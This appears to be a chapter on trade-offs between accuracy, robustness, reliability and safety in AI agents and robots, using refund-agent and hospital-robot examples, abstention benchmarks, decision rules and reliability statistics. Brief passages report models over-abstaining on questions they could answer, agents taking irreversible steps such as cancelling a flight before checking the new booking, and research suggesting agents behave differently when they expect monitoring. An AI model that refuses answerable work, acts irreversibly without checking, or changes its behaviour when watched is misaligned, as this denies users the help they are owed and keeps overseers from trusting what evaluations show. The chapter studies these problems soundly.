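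Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so it would have lowered their scores on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, answering twice scored higher than answering once at every penalty. With no penalty, the models used their two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. Models can thus adjust whether they guess or abstain to the penalty for errors. But with single answers and penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

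Small models may ignore a stated threshold for when to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models got 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer, so at 91% abstention they were declining many that they could have answered correctly. If a shop's agent often declines requests, that does not show that it declines the right ones.

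The best 2026 figures for agents that act come from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent passes the changed task by refusing or asking a question.

| Model | Acts when it should | Declines when it should |
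|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |

Opus declined correctly about 14 points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its completion rate on tasks it should have done was 14 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined correctly 22 points more often than Gemini 3 Flash, and its completion rate was only one point lower. A more restrained model can therefore finish far fewer tasks or almost as many. Across all models and types of task, the correlation between declining correctly and completing tasks was −0.25, a weak conflict. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons do not measure how much finished work one agent would lose by becoming more cautious. Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models.

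Which model suits a shop better depends on the share of requests the agent should decline. If acting wrongly and failing to act are equally bad, Opus makes fewer mistakes than Gemini 3 Flash only when that share is at least 30%. If acting wrongly is nine times as bad as failing to act, the threshold falls to about 5%. The 5% figure is somewhat too low, because Liu and colleagues also count harmless stops as failures when the agent doesn't say why it stopped.

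The harness could make the decision instead of the model, by comparing the model's rating of its own answer with a threshold. Moon tried this after adjusting the ratings to match known results. With a threshold of 50%, it scored better than the "I abstain" instruction when Moon adjusted the ratings on the test questions themselves. But it scored worse than the instruction with a threshold of 75%, when Moon adjusted the ratings on one set of questions and tested on another. The shop would have to adjust the ratings using its own past refunds, and do so again when its requests change.

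### Accuracy and small changes to the input

Suppose the hospital robot uses an image classifier to read ward numbers from its camera. Someone who knows the classifier well may be able to make the robot read ward 6 as ward 8 by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Robustness to such changes is called adversarial robustness. Researchers have disagreed about whether a classifier must lose some accuracy on unaltered images to become adversarially robust.

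Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness must conflict with accuracy for certain simple data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One sturdy clue equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. There are also many faint clues, for example 100, each a random number with an average of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one faint clue matches the label only 62% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 100 matches it 99.87% of the time.

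If an adversary shifts every clue by a small amount, the faint clues stop being reliable, but the sturdy clue still works because a change of less than 1 can't reverse its sign.

| Largest shift | Accuracy from the sturdy clue | Accuracy from the faint clues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.87% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 0.13% |

No cleverer combination of clues escapes the problem. If a classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ, and the adversary can shift each clue by twice the faint clues' average, its accuracy under attack is at most

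δ × p/(1 − p).

For p = 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time under attack. After the shift, the faint clues of a +1 example match those of a −1 example. Only the sturdy clue still points to +1, but it also points to +1 in 5% of genuine −1 examples. A classifier that gets nearly all of those right has learned to ignore the sturdy clue, so it will also get the shifted +1 examples wrong.

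*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected early on that such a shift does not produce a proper adversarial example. When the sturdy clue was already misleading, the shift makes every clue point to the wrong label. Even when the sturdy clue is right, the 100 shifted clues outweigh it, so an expert who knew how the data arose would also choose the other label. A doctored photograph of a ward sign is different because a person can still read the 6.

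*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replied that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". A classifier can be both accurate and robust if images with different labels are always more than twice as far apart as the largest permitted change. For instance, it could give each image the label of the nearest known example, because no permitted change would move an image halfway to one with a different label. In the test sets that the researchers measured, all images of different classes were far enough apart.

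Both results can be true, and both still stand as of 2026. The theorem shows that a trade-off is unavoidable on some data, while the measurements suggest that it is avoidable on common image datasets. But even where a good classifier exists, training may not find it. Tsipras and colleagues found that training for robustness also lowered accuracy on more complex data, and that loss may be due to the training methods. They also found a benefit, which was that what the robust models had learned matched human perception better.

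*Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested whether language models abandon a right answer when someone suggests a wrong one, a cruder disturbance than altered pixels. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, answered 68.5% of questions correctly but gave up every correct answer under such a suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 95.3% correctly and resisted 95.3% of wrong suggestions. Accuracy alone would not have predicted how easily SmolLM3-3B gave way, but Gemini's result shows that a model can be both accurate and resistant to wrong suggestions.

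The hospital can avoid most of the problem by putting a printed code beside each door. If the codes differ from each other in many squares, a small change to the image can't turn one code into another, so the robot gets cues that are both robust and accurate.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that neither reliability nor safety guarantees the other. A system can cause an accident because of how its parts interact, even when every part works as specified.

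One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. No data from the landing survived, so the explanation is only the most probable one. Sensors in the legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines. When the legs unfolded, high above the ground, the movement produced a brief false signal, which was normal for these sensors. The software stored the signal, and when it began to use the touchdown data at a height of 40 metres, it shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. The software's written requirements had not mentioned the false signals.

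Leveson uses "safety" broadly, to include the loss of an uncrewed spacecraft. The lander as a whole was also unreliable, because it did not deliver its service. The case shows that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system, but not whether greater reliability can make a system less safe.

Making a part more reliable can make the whole system less safe if the part does the wrong thing in some situation. Suppose a hospital robot's drawers unlock whenever the power fails, so that nurses can always reach the medicines, and its software restarts a frozen scanner by cutting the scanner's power for a second. If the scanner and the locks share a circuit, every restart unlocks the drawers, even in a public corridor. No part has failed, but a lock that sometimes stuck shut would do less harm because it would leave the medicines exposed less often.

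The fix is often simple once someone has noticed the interaction. The lander's software could have cleared the stored signal before it started using the touchdown data, and the hospital could put the locks on their own circuit. Testing each part against its own specification would not reveal either problem. Leveson recommends starting from the accidents to prevent, such as an open drawer with no nurse present, and working back to the commands that could cause them.

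Reliability and safety also conflict more directly when a robot has to decide whether to stop. Suppose a scanner misses 1% of the people in the robot's way and detects a person who isn't there on 1% of trips. Suppose the hospital then adds more scanners with independent errors.

| The robot stops if | Misses a person | Stops for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Its only scanner detects someone | 1% | 1% |
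| Either of two scanners does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two scanners do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three scanners do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two scanners, the hospital can reduce either missed people or needless stops, but doing so roughly doubles the other. A third scanner reduces both but requires buying more hardware, and shared causes of failure would again shrink the benefit. With only two scanners and frail patients in the corridors, the hospital would probably accept more needless stops to miss fewer people.

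### When the properties help each other

Replanning can raise both robustness and task success. Suppose the hospital robot completes 99% of its trips when the corridor is clear, but a parked bed blocks the way on one trip in 20. If the robot can only wait, it completes 20% of the blocked trips. If it can plan another route, it completes 90%. Replanning therefore raises its robustness, measured as success with the disturbance divided by success without it, from 0.20 to 0.91, and its overall success from 95.1% to 98.6%. Similarly, a second planner let the simulated rovers at LAAS complete many missions that would have failed with only a faulty first planner.

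Safety doesn't automatically improve as well. The other route may lead past a playroom or down a steep ramp, so the planner needs rules for where the robot may not go and where it must slow down. Some blocked trips should still end with a call to a porter.

The order of steps can have the same double benefit for software agents. Liu and colleagues describe a customer who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Seven models cancelled the flight before they detected that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. An agent that checks the new booking first can still complete the request if it is possible, and otherwise the customer keeps a valid ticket. Payment reference numbers have a similar benefit because they let an agent retry safely at once, which also gets the customer's money back sooner.

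## How do designers choose between competing properties?

Suppose the online shop has three new candidates for its refund agent. A and B pay refunds on their own, while C needs a person's approval for every payment. A clerk takes over any request that an agent does not finish.

| Out of 10,000 requests | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 9,600 (96%) | 9,100 (91%) | 8,000 (80%) |
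| Wrong refunds | 50 (0.5%) | 10 (0.1%) | 1 (0.01%) |

No candidate is best on both counts, and three reasonable rules lead to three different choices.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate minus ten times the error rate | 91.0 | 90.0 | 79.9 | A |
| Highest completion rate with at most 0.2% errors | Excluded | 91% | 80% | B |
| Fewest errors, whatever the completion rate | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | C |

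Better measurements would not settle this, because the rules disagree about what the same figures are worth.

### What each rule assumes

In the weighted score, ten completed requests make up for one wrong refund, no matter who gains and who loses. The shop could calculate this ratio from its accounts. If a wrong refund costs $100, including the time to sort it out, and a completed request saves $10 of a clerk's time, the ratio is ten. This weighting is defensible when errors are small, when they are common enough for the shop to estimate their cost, and when the shop that saves the money also bears the losses. The score leaves out anything nobody has added to it, such as the wages of the person who approves C's payments.

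The cap assumes that no gain in completion justifies an error rate above 0.2%, and that reducing errors further below that limit has no value. An agent with 92% completion and 0.19% errors would therefore rank above B, although it would make nearly twice as many errors for one extra percentage point of completion. A cap makes most sense when an outside party sets the limit, for instance in a contract with the shop's bank. It also suits harm that the shop cannot price or that falls on others, like the wiped order records in the earlier comparison.

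Under the safety-first rule, no number of completed refunds justifies one more wrong one. Taken literally, the rule favours an agent that refuses every request, so people who use it usually also set a minimum share of requests that the agent must complete. The choice then depends heavily on that minimum. At 75% the shop still chooses C, but at 85% it chooses B. The rule is easier to defend for a robot that could give a patient the wrong drug than for an agent that issues $80 refunds.

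### Softgoal graphs

These rules compare finished options. Designers also need to find the options and see which requirements conflict. Chung, Mylopoulos and colleagues developed the non-functional requirement (NFR) framework for this purpose. It represents a requirement such as "secure accounts" as a softgoal, a goal with no clear-cut test of success. Designers try to "satisfice" a softgoal, or meet it well enough.

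*The NFR Framework in Action*, a book chapter, works through the design of a credit card system. The developer starts with two softgoals, good security and good performance for accounts, and draws them as clouds. The developer then divides security into integrity, confidentiality and availability, and integrity into complete and accurate accounts. Lines show whether each lower softgoal contributes positively or negatively to the one above. An exclamation mark shows a priority, which may be critical (vital to success) or dominant (concerning a large part of the workload). The lowest level contains the "operationalizations", the concrete design choices that might meet the softgoals. The developer picks among these, records the reasons, and works back up the graph to see how well the choice meets the original softgoals.

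For the refund agent, the top softgoals might be accurate refunds and fast refunds. Human approval improves accuracy but slows refunds down, which is the conflict between option C and the other two. But the framework lets developers divide a softgoal by its subject, as the chapter does with gold and regular credit card accounts. The shop could divide accurate refunds into those up to $200 and those above. Human approval might then be worth having only for the larger refunds, which gives the shop a fourth option.

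The graph shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so it cannot distinguish A from B, which differ only in their rates. Axel van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* addresses this by adding a lightweight quantitative technique for comparing options to the qualitative one.

### Reviewing a design with scenarios

One developer can produce a softgoal graph, but the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) involves the people who will pay for, run, test and use the system. *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) describes nine steps. After presentations of the method, the business goals and the proposed architecture, the group identifies the main design approaches. It breaks down each relevant quality into concrete scenarios, ranks them, and analyses how the design would handle the most important ones. Then a wider group brainstorms more scenarios,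 votes on them and uses those with the most votes as test cases for a second round of analysis. The last step is a report. For a large system that a company depends on, Bass, Clements and Kazman advise expecting 12 to 15 stakeholders.

A scenario specifies a stimulus and a measurable response. One for the refund agent might be "On the evening of a sale, 500 customers an hour ask for refunds, and 95% get a decision within a minute." If C's approver needs 30 seconds for each refund, C can handle 120 an hour. After two hours, 760 customers are waiting, a backlog that the 80% completion rate doesn't measure.

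The analysis looks for three things:

- A risk is an important decision that nobody has made yet, or one whose consequences nobody fully understands.
- A sensitivity point is a design parameter on which some measurable quality strongly depends.
- A trade-off point is a parameter that affects two or more qualities differently.

If the shop requires approval for refunds above a certain amount, that amount is a trade-off point. Lowering it from $200 to $50 would prevent more wrong refunds but make more customers wait.

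Kazman and colleagues look for trends instead of predicting the values of the qualities, which they consider impossible early in design. The trends help the team focus its later modelling and prototyping on the decisions that matter. ATAM therefore shows the team where it must choose, but not how much of one quality to give up for another. *Using Economic Considerations to Choose Among Architecture Design Alternatives* (Asundi, Kazman and Klein, 2001), a later report from the same institute, uses economics for that step.

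### Limits on average cost

When an agent learns its behaviour or computes it, designers can write a cap into the mathematics. A Markov decision process describes a series of choices. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The constrained version adds a cost, such as 1 for each wrong refund, and asks for the policy that solves

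maximize E[R(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ d.

Here R is the total reward over a run, C the total cost, E the average over many runs, and d the limit. To solve it, programs often use the Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into a price λ:

L(π, λ) = E[R(π)] − λ(E[C(π)] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The program looks for the policy with the highest L at the current value of λ. It then raises λ if that policy's cost exceeds d, or lowers λ, though never below zero, if the cost is below d.

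The three refund agents can serve as the three policies, with each request as a run and the error limit d set at 0.2%. At λ = 10, the best policy is A, whose error rate exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Above 12.5, the best policy is B, whose error rate is well below the limit, so λ falls. It settles at 12.5, where A and B tie. The best solution is then to send a random quarter of requests to A and the rest to B, which gives an error rate of exactly 0.2% and a completion rate of 92.25%, slightly higher than B's alone.

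The first two rules are closely related. At the margin, capping wrong refunds at 0.2% has the same effect as treating each wrong refund as equal in weight to 12.5 completed requests. If the shop relaxed the cap by a tenth of a percentage point, its completion rate would rise by 1.25 percentage points.

A limit on average loss still allows rare, very large losses. Suppose one agent wrongly pays out $80 once in 1,000 requests, and another wrongly pays out $80,000 once in a million. Both lose eight cents per request on average, so both meet a limit of ten cents. Over a year of 100,000 requests, the first loses about $8,000. The second will probably lose nothing, but it has nearly a 10% chance of losing at least $80,000, which might put the shop out of business.

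An average can also hide which users experience the errors. An overall error rate of 0.1% could mean a 5% rate for the one customer in fifty who writes in Spanish and no errors for anyone else.

Designers can add more constraints, such as keeping the chance in any year of losing over $1,000 on a single payment below 1%, or the error rate for each language below 0.2%. To prevent the largest losses, it is simpler to have the payment system refuse any refund above the price of the order. This block also works while the agent is still learning, when its policy may not yet meet these constraints.

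### Function, budget or validation

Once designers have chosen a property, they have to secure it in the design. DSPE's *From Taxonomy to Intervention*, a June 2026 article by Erik Puik in Mikroniek, the magazine of the Dutch Society for Precision Engineering, distinguishes three ways to do so. Puik, a professor at Fontys University of Applied Sciences in Eindhoven, complains that academics ask what a non-functional requirement is, while engineers need to know how to safeguard it. The article offers three questions, in this order:

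1. Can the property become a function? If so, engineers build the function and verify that it works.
2. If not, is the property of the whole a sum over the parts? If so, each part gets a budget, and engineers monitor it throughout the project.
3. If neither, engineers validate the property on the complete system.

Designers can translate the property "gives no patient another's medicine" into a function that has the hospital robot read the marker at the door and the nurse's badge before it unlocks a drawer. Testers can then try wrong doors and wrong badges. If the translation is incomplete, however, every function can pass its tests while the property still fails. For example, if the pharmacist puts the wrong box in the drawer, the robot will check the door and the badge correctly and still deliver the wrong medicine. A complete translation would also need a check when the pharmacist loads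 the drawer.

Designers can budget the robot's reaction time by giving each part a share of it. RobMoSys, a European project on robot software, gives a similar example of a chain of components from sensor to motor, each of which adds a delay. The hospital robot's required distance from people assumed a total of 0.2 seconds. The designers might allow 0.08 seconds for the scanner, 0.07 for the software and 0.05 for the brakes. If the supplier then delivers a scanner that needs 0.18 seconds, either the other parts have to become faster or the required distance at 1.2 metres per second grows from 3.40 to 3.68 metres. Budgets also fail when the delays cannot simply be added because one part slows another. The map software and the scanner software may each meet their limits when running alone but miss them when competing for the same processor.

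Whether the robot gets in the nurses' way depends on the whole system, including the robot's size, its route, where it waits for the lift and how busy the ward is, so the hospital has to try it on a ward. Problems of this kind are typically found too late. For example, the trial may show that the robot is too wide to wait by the lift when a bed comes out, when nobody can afford a new body. Pushing a cardboard model on wheels along the corridor in the first month could have revealed the problem.

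Designers can check some properties of the whole system before the robot is finished, using a model of how its components connect. RobMoSys describes a hospital robot that needs a camera to navigate but must not let pictures of patients leave the robot. The builder traces every flow of data from the camera to any service that outsiders can reach. A component that reads a door plate and passes on only the room's name makes the data harmless, provided the builder can trust that component.

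The DSPE article gives fault tolerance, safety and security as examples for the first question. That classification seems too simple for safety. When the drawers unlocked each time the robot restarted its scanner, the cause was a shared circuit, not a faulty function, and an engineer who stopped at the first "yes" would have missed it. The article allows mixed forms, such as shielding each component against electrical interference and then measuring the whole machine, and safety probably belongs with these. The scheme comes from over three decades of engineering practice, but it is conceptual, and Puik acknowledges that nobody has validated it empirically. It also deals with one property at a time, so it helps designers only after they have settled the conflicts between properties.

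### A decision table for language-model agents

Designers of language-model agents face many choices at once, such as how the agent plans, what it remembers and who checks its work. In *Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected what researchers have reported about such choices. (Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, including language models.) The current version covers research up to July 2025. They selected 55 studies from 19,644 search results and found 11 more by following citations to and from these. They extracted 74 design options from the 66 studies and rated them in a table against nine qualities, including performance, reliability, robustness, security and maintainability, on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive.

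One row is close to the choice between B and C. The table rates human review of an agent's work as strongly positive for reliability, robustness and resilience, positive for security and negative for performance. These ratings agree with the shop's figures, but they give only the likely direction of an effect, so the shop could not learn from them that approval lowers completion by 11 points. "Performance" also combines accuracy with speed and cost, which human review may affect in opposite ways. None of the table's nine columns covers safety.

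Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that audits company accounts. Its architect ranks reliability and a traceable record above speed. Several parallel lines of reasoning might solve more tasks, but they are hard to reproduce in an audit, so the architect chooses a single line with self-checks. The architect also adds long-term memory so that the agent does not forget audit rules partway through a large batch, although this makes the system more complex. The example shows how to use the table, but it includes no test of the agent.

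The evaluation was a survey of 12 experts, half of them from industry. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the table an average of 4.17 for clarity and 4.58 for usefulness. Some wanted numbers for the effects and a column for cost. The experts did not check the individual ratings, which one researcher derived from the studies and a second reviewed. The survey also did not test whether architects make better choices with the table than without it. The table is probably most useful as a list of side effects to ask about.

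### Requirements in a robot's behaviour tree

Designers can attach such requirements to a robot's behaviour tree, which selects its next action. Ghzouli, Wohlrab and Horkoff (2025), in *Extending Behavior Trees for Robotic Missions with Quality Requirements*, add two kinds of annotation to the tree. Early in a project, a designer can mark an action with a quality, such as performance, that it should satisfice, or meet well enough. Later the designer adds a measurable requirement that the action must satisfy. In their example, a laboratory robot that carries test tubes must reach its charging station within 30 seconds, have at least 3% of its battery left after driving to the work station, and process the labels on the tubes without sending them elsewhere.

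The designer can make a requirement, such as a cap on delay, part of the robot's function by treating it as a hard constraint, so that an action fails if it breaks the constraint. In the hospital robot's tree, "deliver to ward 6" could fail after 20 minutes, and the tree would then move on to the next branch, "call a porter".

Six people, three from industry and three from universities, watched a 20 to 30 minute demonstration of the language and filled in a survey, but did not try the language themselves. All said using it in their work would be feasible, and all liked having the qualities visible in the tree from an early stage. Participants asked for automatic monitoring while the robot runs, which developers now have to do by hand, and for probabilities, such as a 90% chance of reaching the charger in 30 seconds. The request for probabilities matters most for dependability, because dependability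 can be judged only over many runs.

*Enhancing Non-functional Requirements Elicitation and Analysis of Robotic Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Raunak Bag, uses a language model to write the tree for a task at RoboCup@Home 2024, a competition for domestic robots. In the task, the robot carries out three commands from an operator. An analyst interviews the team about each step and writes a profile of what that step requires, which then goes into the language model's prompt. To count objects, for example, the robot must recognise the type of object correctly, count objects of the same type even when their colours differ, and have enough light. In a second version, a language model also writes the profile, and another instance checks it against the competition's rules.

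The thesis demonstrates both methods on paper. It proposes comparing the competition scores of robots with and without profiles but reports no such comparison, and the times and scores in its example are illustrative. The example also shows that a requirement can change between the profile and the tree. For the command to fetch a yellow mug, the safety profile requires 0.4 metres of clearance from obstacles and people. But the prompt specifies 0.3 metres, and the finished tree uses 0.3 metres for driving and 0.4 metres only for stopping near a person. A team that generates trees this way should check the numbers in the tree against the profile, which ordinary code can do.

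### Are the weights and caps only guesses?

All these methods rest on numbers that are largely invented. Nobody knows that avoiding a wrong refund is worth ten completed requests, or that 0.2% is acceptable and 0.3% is not. But designers who refuse to name a number still imply one when they choose. A shop that chooses B over A gives up 500 completed requests to avoid 40 wrong refunds, so it acts as if avoiding one wrong refund were worth at least 12.5 completed requests.

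Often the shop doesn't need the exact number. Sensitivity analysis varies an uncertain number and looks for the points where the decision changes.

| Completed requests that one wrong refund cancels out | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 12.5 | A |
| 12.5 to 122 | B |
| More than 122 | C |

B is best over a nearly tenfold range of weights, so managers who disagree about whether the weight is 20 or 100 can choose B without settling the question. Any cap from 0.1% up to just under 0.5% also leads to B. But the original weight of ten is close to 12.5, where A and B tie. The weight would be 12.5 if a completed request saved $8 of a clerk's time instead of $10. A and B also tie at a weight of ten if A's true error rate is 0.6%. A shop that favours A should therefore check the value of the time saved and A's error rate first.

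The analysis covers only the numbers that somebody thought to vary. It would not have shown the queue for C's approver on the evening of a sale, which is a reason to work through scenarios as well.

The other reply is that the shop can revise its numbers once the agent is in service. Suppose it starts with B and finds that wrong refunds cost $300 each on average, because many lead to disputes. The weight rises to 30, but B is still the right choice. At $1,500 each, the weight would be 150 and the shop should switch to C. People who receive money by mistake seldom report it, so a clerk has to check a random sample of payments to find the errors.

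Starting with C and loosening the rules later may be wiser. Each payment the approver rejects shows an error the agent would have made, and the shop learns which kinds of request can safely skip approval. The managers should decide beforehand what evidence would justify a change and who may approve it. Otherwise they may be tempted to raise the cap whenever the agent exceeds it.

Revising a limit works for errors that are frequent and survivable. If the hospital accepts one wrong drawer in a million deliveries and the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, it will take about 27 years to make a million deliveries. The hospital will not learn from experience in time whether it chose the right limit, so it has to set the limit cautiously and rely on the locks.

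## How much evidence shows that an agent is dependable enough?

Suppose the refund agent handles 100 test requests without a wrong refund. An agent that gets one request in 50 wrong would still pass that test 13% of the time (0.98^100), so passing doesn't rule out that error rate. The rarer the failures must be, the more clean trials a buyer needs. For the rarest failures, nobody can run enough trials, so engineers also have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

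### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 operations.

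| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A single robot making 100 deliveries a day would need 82 years to demonstrate that it meets the hospital's limit of one wrong drawer in a million deliveries. A hundred identical robots working at the same rate would need about ten months. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years.

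"With 95% confidence" means that an agent whose true failure rate is 3/n would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. That probability also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ten failures raise it to about 17/n. An agent can therefore fail some trials and still meet a loose requirement. When the shop compared its three candidates, agent B made 10 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests. Its true error rate is below 0.17% with 95% confidence, which meets the shop's cap of 0.2%.

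The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the shop runs 300 different messages 100 times each, its 30,000 runs may not all be independent. When an agent always fails on the same requests, the repeats add no information, so a clean record would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. The messages must also resemble what customers send, and the checker must recognise wrong refunds. If it misses half of them, the shop needs twice as many trials.

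### Failures too rare to test for

Regulators commonly require that a system on a passenger aircraft cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that system over 30 years. The total risk is higher because each aircraft has many critical systems.

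In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a test would have to run before a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission failed. On average, it would take 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the work enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that show up often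 first, and the remaining ones show up rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Redundancy makes an agent more dependable only if its components fail independently enough, which is also hard to show. Suppose three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if shared mistakes make them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably still show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can reveal that programs are not independent but cannot establish that they are independent enough.

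Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for what a clean record is worth to someone with no other information. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A robot that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 99% chance of completing its next ten-hour shift without failure, but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To claim much more than the test shows, an observer must start with strong, well-founded beliefs about the design. A good record with earlier products provides some support for such beliefs. However, if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past uses, similar reasoning gives only an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed again.

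Both papers conclude that testing alone cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability in complex software. Littlewood and Strigini still held this view in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With enough simulated hours, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the checker can be trusted. They also rejected a fixed limit that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the reliability people can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they have the resources to gather.

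### When the agent or its surroundings change

A record without failures is evidence only about the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair may introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without trouble can rule this out. Replacing the language model in the refund agent is a much larger change, since it can alter every decision. The shop can at least repeat 30,000 simulated requests for each new model. The hospital has to collect real deliveries, and its robot needs a month to complete 3,000 without a failure, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the supplier updates the navigation network every month, no version will ever have more than a month of evidence.

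A good record in one setting also doesn't show that an agent will be dependable in another. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. With improved models and a second agent as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 serving different customers at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

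The failure rate can also change as customers learn. If one of them posts online a message that gets a refund without a return, later requests are no longer independent trials with a constant failure rate. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that some research suggests agents behave differently when they expect monitoring, so test results may mislead even when the requests are realistic.

### The record of self-driving cars

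Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

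Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's distance but does not settle their question, because their figure assumes no deaths. A single fatal crash would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo reports no separate rate for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It compares more common outcomes instead.

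| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The published figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count and could partly reflect luck, but even an expected count of nine would be less than a sixth of 58.

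The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They cover all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the comparison is with present traffic rather than with a sober and attentive driver. It leaves out motorways and does not adjust for the time of day, and snow is rare in the cities Waymo serves. Waymo raises the human rate of crashes causing any injury to allow for the 32% of such crashes that nobody reports to the police. Its count of its own cars' serious crashes may be slightly low, since it includes only those confirmed by a police report, and some reports were unavailable.

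*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes a person would have reported, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. No other company publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for the rest of the industry.

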